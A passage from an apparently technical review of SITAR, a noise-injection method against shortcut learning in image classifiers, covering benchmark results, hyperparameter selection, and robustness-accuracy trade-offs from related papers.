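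The figures don't support that description. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds for this experiment. If the ± values are standard deviations over three seeds, as in the CelebA and Waterbirds table, the standard error of the difference between SITAR and ERM is 1.28 points, so the gap of 1.63 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. With ten seeds and the same ± values, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors.

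Camelyon17 results are unusually variable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the OOD test hospital. The range remained wide after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it. SITAR and ERM both have about 95% in-distribution accuracy, and a 1.6-point difference between them could come from small differences in architecture or training.

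Another ERM model, reported in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), scored 78.7% on one held-out hospital and 67.3% on the other. Its average, weighted by the number of images, is 70.6%, about 11 points below the ERM score in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Pooling the hospitals is sound if neither influenced training or the choice of settings, but it hides the difference between them. Many other papers use one of the two hospitals for validation and report accuracy only on the other, so their scores are not comparable with SITAR's.

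Pal and colleagues' explanation of the result is also doubtful. They state that the hospital correlates with the label and that SITAR's scores identified this shortcut, but the benchmark contains equal numbers of tumour and normal images from each hospital. A dimension that encodes only the hospital therefore has almost no correlation with the label and should receive almost no noise. The classifier could still rely on a staining pattern that happens to accompany tumours in the training hospitals, but showing this would require examining the highest-scoring dimensions.

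Other approaches reach much higher accuracy on this benchmark. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a leaderboard that collects scores from papers, lists 92.1% for ERM with augmentation designed for the task and 95.4% for a self-supervised vision transformer. On a related leaderboard, Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS (test)*, a linear classifier on features from the pretrained network Phikon reaches 97.1%. These methods use more knowledge of the task or more pretraining than SITAR, but they are the better choice for anyone who just needs an accurate tumour classifier.

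### Choosing the settings fairly

SITAR's results depend on α, λ and β, so the data used to choose them are part of the method. Ignoring the shortcut could not raise a classifier's validation accuracy in the first version, but it could raise the worst-group accuracy used in the pretrained experiments. Those experiments therefore use group labels to choose the settings, though not to train the classifier.

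The test images must not influence this choice. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that even standard protocols for testing on new kinds of data may leak information about the test set.

The make-up of the validation set also affects how reliably it can be used to choose between settings. *SAGE* and *Whitening Improves Robustness* both use 1,199 validation images for Waterbirds, but *SAGE* includes 133 waterbirds on land and *Whitening Improves Robustness* only 13. One mistake in that group changes its accuracy by 0.75 points with 133 images and by 7.7 points with 13, so choosing between settings on the basis of 13 images would be largely a matter of luck.

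#### Without group labels

A classifier's mistakes can be used in place of missing group labels. NCT, the method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, trains a classifier and divides each class into the images the classifier got right and those it got wrong. It then trains further classifiers to recognise these easy and hard subclasses. To decide when to stop dividing, NCT groups the validation images by predicted subclass and uses the lowest accuracy among the groups.

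The division works because a classifier that follows the shortcut makes most of its mistakes on counterexamples. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 95% of images and the classifier follows the shortcut 98% of the time. Counterexamples then make up

(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 72%

of its mistakes, although they are only 5% of the data.

A simpler version could help tune SITAR. The user would train an ERM classifier, split the validation images into those it classifies correctly and those it doesn't, and choose the settings that give SITAR the highest accuracy on whichever part it does worse on. On ColorMNIST images with the training set's colour pattern, the colour rule would score 100% on one part and 0% on the other. A perfect shape classifier would score about 75% on both, so this procedure would select it over the colour rule. Mislabelled images, or images that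 are hard for other reasons, can distort the split.

If the validation set contains no counterexamples, the split provides no information about the shortcut. The user can still increase λα² until sensitivity to the chosen axis stops falling, with a limit set in advance on the loss of validation accuracy. This needs no group labels, but it does not test whether the chosen axis is the right one.

### Current scores on the standard benchmarks

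No one seems to have independently replicated SITAR or used it as a baseline in a later paper. The SITAR paper links to no code, which makes replication harder. Any comparison of SITAR with current methods therefore relies on Pal and colleagues' own scores.

The table compares worst-group accuracies on the standard splits, using figures from Pal and colleagues, *Discovering Latent Groups* and *Optimal Transport Reweighting*. Where the last two papers give different figures for a method, the table shows both. Group DRO reduces the loss on whichever training group currently has the highest loss. ExMap infers groups from heatmaps of the image regions a classifier uses. POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, gives more weight to training images that resemble validation images from the minority groups.

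| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6%, 63.3% | 47.7%, 40.3% |
| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8%, 86.7% | 81.5%, 81.1% |
| SITAR | Validation, to choose settings | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6%, 90.7% | 89.3% |

SITAR does much better than ERM but worse than the best methods, including two that use no group labels. On Waterbirds, the gap between SITAR and NCT is only 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much. On CelebA, NCT beats SITAR by 5.0 points and POTER beats it by 9.3. A user who already has a validation set with group labels can apparently get better results by using it with POTER than by using it only to choose SITAR's settings.

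These scores come from standard training sets, which contain counterexamples and so favour methods that find and use them. The scores don't show which method would do best without counterexamples, which is when SITAR's assumption about shortcuts matters most.

Wrong training labels can also change the ranking. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* notes that Waterbirds already contains some, and tests the effect of adding more. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped at random, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while POTER's fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. The test did not include SITAR, but SITAR's formula partly predicts how flipped labels would affect it. With balanced classes, randomly flipping a share η of the labels multiplies every dimension's correlation with the label by 1 − 2η. The relative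 noise scales stay the same, so the noise still targets the same dimensions. At η = 0.3, however, the penalty falls to 16% of its original strength, and the user would have to multiply α by 2.5 to restore it.

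## When insensitivity costs accuracy

Training a classifier to ignore a direction can lower its accuracy in two ways. If the direction carries a shortcut, the classifier gives up information that helped on data like the training data, and no training method can avoid that loss. The noise can also weaken the classifier's use of core features, though better-chosen directions, more data or a different objective could in principle prevent this.

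In ColorMNIST, ignoring colour lowers the best possible accuracy on data like the training data from 90% to 75%. The size of the reduction depends on how well colour predicts the label. If colour matched the label in only 70% of images, ignoring it would not reduce the best accuracy, because shape predicts the label better whenever the two disagree. However, predictions would be less certain on average. Shape would be right 87.5% of the time when colour agrees with it and 56% when it doesn't, but a classifier that ignores colour would have to assign a probability of 75% in both cases. Its best average cross-entropy would be 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a classifier that uses both cues.

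*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the same conflict in general terms. A classifier maximises accuracy on a fixed distribution by using every predictive correlation, but to be robust it must ignore the unstable ones. The paper proposes judging models by their accuracy under interventions, such as a change of background. This standard is sensible for a classifier that will face such changes, but it does not recover the 15 points lost on data like the training data.

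### SITAR with weak and strong shortcuts

Pal and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label in ColorMNIST while keeping SITAR's settings fixed. The table gives in-distribution accuracy, then OOD accuracy. The second column shows the highest in-distribution accuracy that any classifier could reach.

| Colour matches label | Ceiling | ERM | JTT | LfF | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 74.4 / 73.8 | 55.3 / 56.3 | 59.8 / 58.5 | 68.8 / 69.9 |
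| 70% | 75% | 73.8 / 66.7 | 63.2 / 53.6 | 68.5 / 64.3 | 69.7 / 70.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 83.2 / 27.3 | 74.7 / 61.2 | 69.1 / 69.6 | 72.1 / 71.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 70.8 / 70.3 |

SITAR's advantage is clearest in the last row, where the training set contains no counterexamples. The other three methods learn the colour rule and get every OOD image wrong, while SITAR classifies 70.3% correctly. In distribution, SITAR scores 29.2 points lower than ERM, and 25 of those points are unavoidable.

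The first row isolates the avoidable loss of accuracy, because colour carries no information there. Ignoring it should not lower accuracy, yet SITAR scores 5.6 points lower than ERM. The paper's introduction states that performance does not degrade when there is no shortcut. Its results section reports a modest trade-off and attributes it to enforcing invariance in general, but invariance to an uninformative colour does not in itself reduce accuracy.

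SITAR's scoring rule is a likelier cause. Colour's correlation with the label is zero in this case, so the noise falls mainly on the shape dimensions, especially the most informative ones. SITAR therefore shrinks the weights on those dimensions more than the others, which can change predictions in a way that shrinking all the shape weights by the same factor would not. Suppose two uncorrelated shape dimensions have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the label. In the linear example used earlier, ordinary training weights them 2 to 1, but with a = 11 the weights are almost equal, and the output's correlation with the label falls from 0.45 to 0.43.

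The autoencoder could also be responsible, since ten latent numbers may not preserve every detail of a digit's shape. A run with the same autoencoder and no noise would separate the two explanations. Pal and colleagues don't report such a run or any standard deviations for this table.

JTT and LfF lose far more accuracy than SITAR in the first row. Without a shortcut, most of the misclassified images they emphasise have flipped labels, so the extra weight probably teaches the classifier those wrong labels.

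SITAR's two scores differ by at most 1.1 points in each row. Leftover reliance on colour would separate the two scores when the shortcut is strong, so SITAR falls short of 75% because it makes weaker use of shape.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut will mislead the classifier in use. For a mix of images from the in-distribution and OOD sets, on these figures, SITAR beats ERM once the OOD share exceeds about 20% in the 90% row, 29% in the 100% row and 54% in the 70% row, but it doesn't beat ERM at any share in the 50% row.

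SITAR also had lower average accuracy than ERM on photographs in the experiments with pretrained encoders. It scored 93.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 97.3% for ERM, and 92.9% on CelebA, compared with 95.6%. The ERM scores come from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of these gaps.

### Why removing a shortcut can hurt when data are scarce

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give two known reasons why removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. The core features may be too noisy or limited to replace it, or removing it may damage the core features. They then prove that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies.

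The model is linear regression without label noise. The target y and the shortcut s are each a weighted sum of the core features, so s adds no information beyond them. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training yields the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + c z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

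- Without the shortcut, training puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and predicts 2z₁.
- With the shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The prediction is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + c z₂.

The training example contains no information about z₂, whose correct weight is 2. The first model gives it a weight of 0 and the second a weight of c. Removing the shortcut therefore raises the error if c is between 0 and 4 and lowers it if c is outside that range.

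For the general case, split y and s into the parts that the training examples determine and the parts they leave undetermined. Let w be the shortcut's weight in the full model. On the test data, let A be the average product of the undetermined parts of y and s, and B the average square of the undetermined part of s. Removing the shortcut then changes the squared error by

2wA − w²B

Removing the shortcut raises the error if this quantity is positive. That happens when the shortcut's relation to the target in the undetermined directions resembles the one in training and w is not too large. Khani and Liang also prove that the relation between s and y does not by itself determine whether removal raises the error. Even in a balanced dataset, where the shortcut and the target are independent, removing the shortcut can raise it.

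Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. Suppose the only training example has y = 2, and z₁ and two shortcuts all equal 1. Training gives each a weight of 2/3. Without the second shortcut, the first one's weight rises to 1. Khani and Liang found a similar effect in CelebA, where a network predicted whether a person wore lipstick and earrings were a shortcut. When they removed hair colour from the network's inputs, its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. After suppressing one axis, a user should therefore remeasure the classifier's sensitivity to the others.

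### Why harmless changes to the input can raise the error

Noise on a shortcut changes how well the input fits its label, but training on changes that leave the correct answer alone, such as a slight rotation, can also raise the error on unaltered data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, under the same assumptions as Khani and Liang: a linear rule, no label noise, and training that picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

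Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. Ordinary training finds the weights (0, 0, 2). If we add an altered copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 2, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2). The error in the first weight falls from 2 to 1, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 1.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the first two features in the test data, and suppose all three features are uncorrelated with mean zero. The squared error is 4V₁ with ordinary training and V₁ + V₂ with the altered copy. If V₂ is more than three times V₁, the extra correct example makes the model worse.

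Raghunathan and colleagues prove that any of three conditions rules this out:

- The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- The original and altered examples together determine every weight.
- There is a single altered example, and it lies along a principal component of the data.

A β-VAE's penalty pushes the latent representation towards satisfying the first condition, so adding noise to the latents may have a minor advantage over adding it to the pixels. But the theorem covers only linear models and changes that preserve the label, so it gives no guarantee for SITAR.

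#### Robust self-training

The remedy that both papers propose is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data in two steps.

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples and use it to label the unlabelled ones.
2. Train a robust model on both sets.

In the linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust model's error on unaltered inputs is no higher than the ordinary model's. The robust model's error is the same on altered and unaltered inputs. They also tested the method against adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images.

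| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency term on unlabelled images, without the ordinary model's labels | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Self-training recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy and also improved robustness. The last row shows that the extra images alone are not enough. A consistency term on them only penalises unstable outputs, whereas training on the ordinary model's labels also keeps the outputs accurate.

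Khani and Liang used self-training to counter shortcuts, with 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled images per task. In one task, the network had to classify the left-hand of two digits, and the right-hand digit belonged to the same class in 90% of images. The other was the lipstick task. The "with shortcut" network also received the right-hand digit's label in the digit task and whether the person wore earrings in the lipstick task. The other networks received only the image.

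| Test images | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Without shortcut, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, all | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digit | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Lipstick, all | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Earrings but no lipstick | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Earrings and lipstick | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy by a point or less, but accuracy in some groups changed by 11 to 26 points. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy. In the digit task, however, it also reversed more than two thirds of the improvement on images with different digits.

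This is probably because the model that labels the unlabelled images uses the shortcut. On ColorMNIST, an ERM model's labels would mostly follow colour and, like the frozen consistency target discussed earlier, would push the second model back towards relying on colour. Self-training is therefore much safer for making a classifier insensitive to harmless changes than to shortcuts.

### Noise in every direction

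Most published results on noise and accuracy concern equal noise on all pixels. They show what happens when nobody chooses the directions.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains why CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise became more robust to every kind of noise and to many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast. Pixel noise has much of its energy in high frequencies (abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels), while fog and contrast mainly alter low frequencies (gradual changes across the image). Training with noise makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

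*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that adding noise to the low frequencies made networks less accurate on foggy images, because natural images consist mostly of low-frequency content and the noise destroys it. It also notes that suppressing high-frequency features considerably lowers accuracy on clean images.

A mixture of alterations works better. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added patterns of many frequencies to AugMix, which combines random image edits, and greatly reduced the network's errors across the whole frequency range.

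#### Noise with a consistency term

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis measured how their method, DiGN, affects accuracy on clean images. The table gives that accuracy first, then accuracy on images with types of noise not used in training.

| Dataset (ResNet-18) | Ordinary training | Noise only | DiGN | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 / 60.3 | 91.6 / 89.9 | 93.6 / 90.9 | 94.9 / 85.0 |
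| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 / 30.6 | 67.8 / 65.5 | 72.8 / 68.4 | 76.4 / 57.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.1 / 24.5 | 51.3 / 37.3 | 56.0 / 39.5 | 60.4 / 31.3 |

DiGN lost 0.7 to 3.1 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 15 to 38 points on noisy ones. Training with noise but without the consistency term reduced clean accuracy more and improved noisy accuracy less, although the change of prediction loss mentioned earlier may explain part of this. For every method, the researchers kept the training checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy on the test set, so all the clean scores are slightly inflated.

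DiGN outperforms AugMix only on noise. A DenseNet-121's accuracy over all types of corruption on CIFAR-10 was 75.2% after ordinary training, 85.1% with DiGN, 87.9% with AugMix and 90.0% with both. Using both also gave 94.4% accuracy on clean images, half a percentage point higher than ordinary training.

#### Grouping noisy images by class

SITAR and DiGN compare each noisy example with its own clean copy. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025) loosen this pairing in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*. Their loss acts on the features just before the last layer. It pulls clean and noisy images of a class to within a set distance of the class centre and pushes the centres away from the decision boundaries.

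The tests used CIFAR-10 and 1,897 photographs of dry, wet and icy roads. The noisy test images had about as much noise as the training images. The last column is for road images with random patches masked. None of the methods was trained on masked images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | Roads, clean | Roads, noisy | Roads, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.7% | 64.9% | 96.8% | 59.3% | 89.9% |
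| Noisy images | 89.6% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 95.0% | 80.2% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5% | 90.1% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 87.9% |
| Stability training | 91.1% | 89.1% | 96.1% | 92.9% | 81.0% |
| Discriminative loss | 92.7% | 91.2% | 97.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

The discriminative loss appears to remove the trade-off partly because it has a benefit unrelated to noise. A classifier trained with this loss but without noisy images reached 94.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. If the other settings were the same, adding noise lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points, and the loss function's benefit offset that drop. On the road images, the improvement over ordinary training on clean photographs was two images in a test set of about 380.

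In the second row, a network trained only on noisy road images did better on noisy test images than on clean ones, because clean images were unlike its training data. SITAR could have the same problem, since it also computes its prediction loss only on noisy representations and then runs without noise. Adding a prediction loss on the clean representation would be an easy safeguard, and Nguyen and colleagues' third row suggests it could recover much of the lost accuracy.

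#### Recent work

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternate between clean and noisy training phases. They report improvements on all three kinds of data with almost no added computation. They attribute this to the noisy phases helping training escape poor solutions and the clean phases keeping the network from losing useful features. They scale the noisy updates to match the size of the clean gradients to limit disruption when the data change.

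For larger models, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning without noise. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports fine-tuning two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while varying the share of training examples that contained a misleading cue from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, both models did better on kinds of misleading cue they had not seen in training, but worse on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that the models had relied on shortcuts for the ordinary examples, which would make part of the drop in accuracy unavoidable. Alternatively, fine-tuning mostly on misleading cues may make a model rely less on cues that are usually right. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the size of the trade-off may differ in newer ones.

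### When robustness came without a loss

Robustness reduces accuracy least when the suppressed direction carries little information about the label. The angle of a photograph, for example, is little help in telling a cat from a lorry. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on randomly rotated and shifted images, accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 67.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. The planted timestamps on ImageNet are a similar case, and RR-ClArC suppressed them with an accuracy loss of at most 0.2 points.

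The remaining features must also be good enough to make up for the information the classifier loses. In Khani and Liang's digit task, the accuracy gap between the networks with and without the shortcut shrank as the number of labelled images grew, because the networks learned to read the left digit better. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also shrank with more labelled images.

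Larger networks may also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. DiGN lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.0 points. In a network with five times as many channels per layer, clean accuracy was 75.3% with and without DiGN, while DiGN raised accuracy on noisy images from 39.2% to 70.5%.

Finally, the penalty must be weak enough not to damage useful features. Levi and colleagues tested a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, using a method that lets the network learn to reduce the injected noise. Accuracy on clean images was 91.0% without noise, 91.0% with moderate noise and 89.0% with strong noise on the input. Longer training recovered some of the accuracy lost to strong noise. Training on noisy images, where the network cannot reduce the noise, gave only 84.6%.

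Ordinary validation accuracy cannot identify that level for a shortcut, as explained earlier. A score that gives equal weight to every combination of label and shortcut value can identify it if the validation set contains counterexamples. On ColorMNIST, the colour rule scores 50% under this weighting and a perfect shape classifier scores 75%. As λα² increases, the score should rise while the classifier relies less on colour, then fall once the noise begins to damage its use of shape, so the best setting is at the peak.
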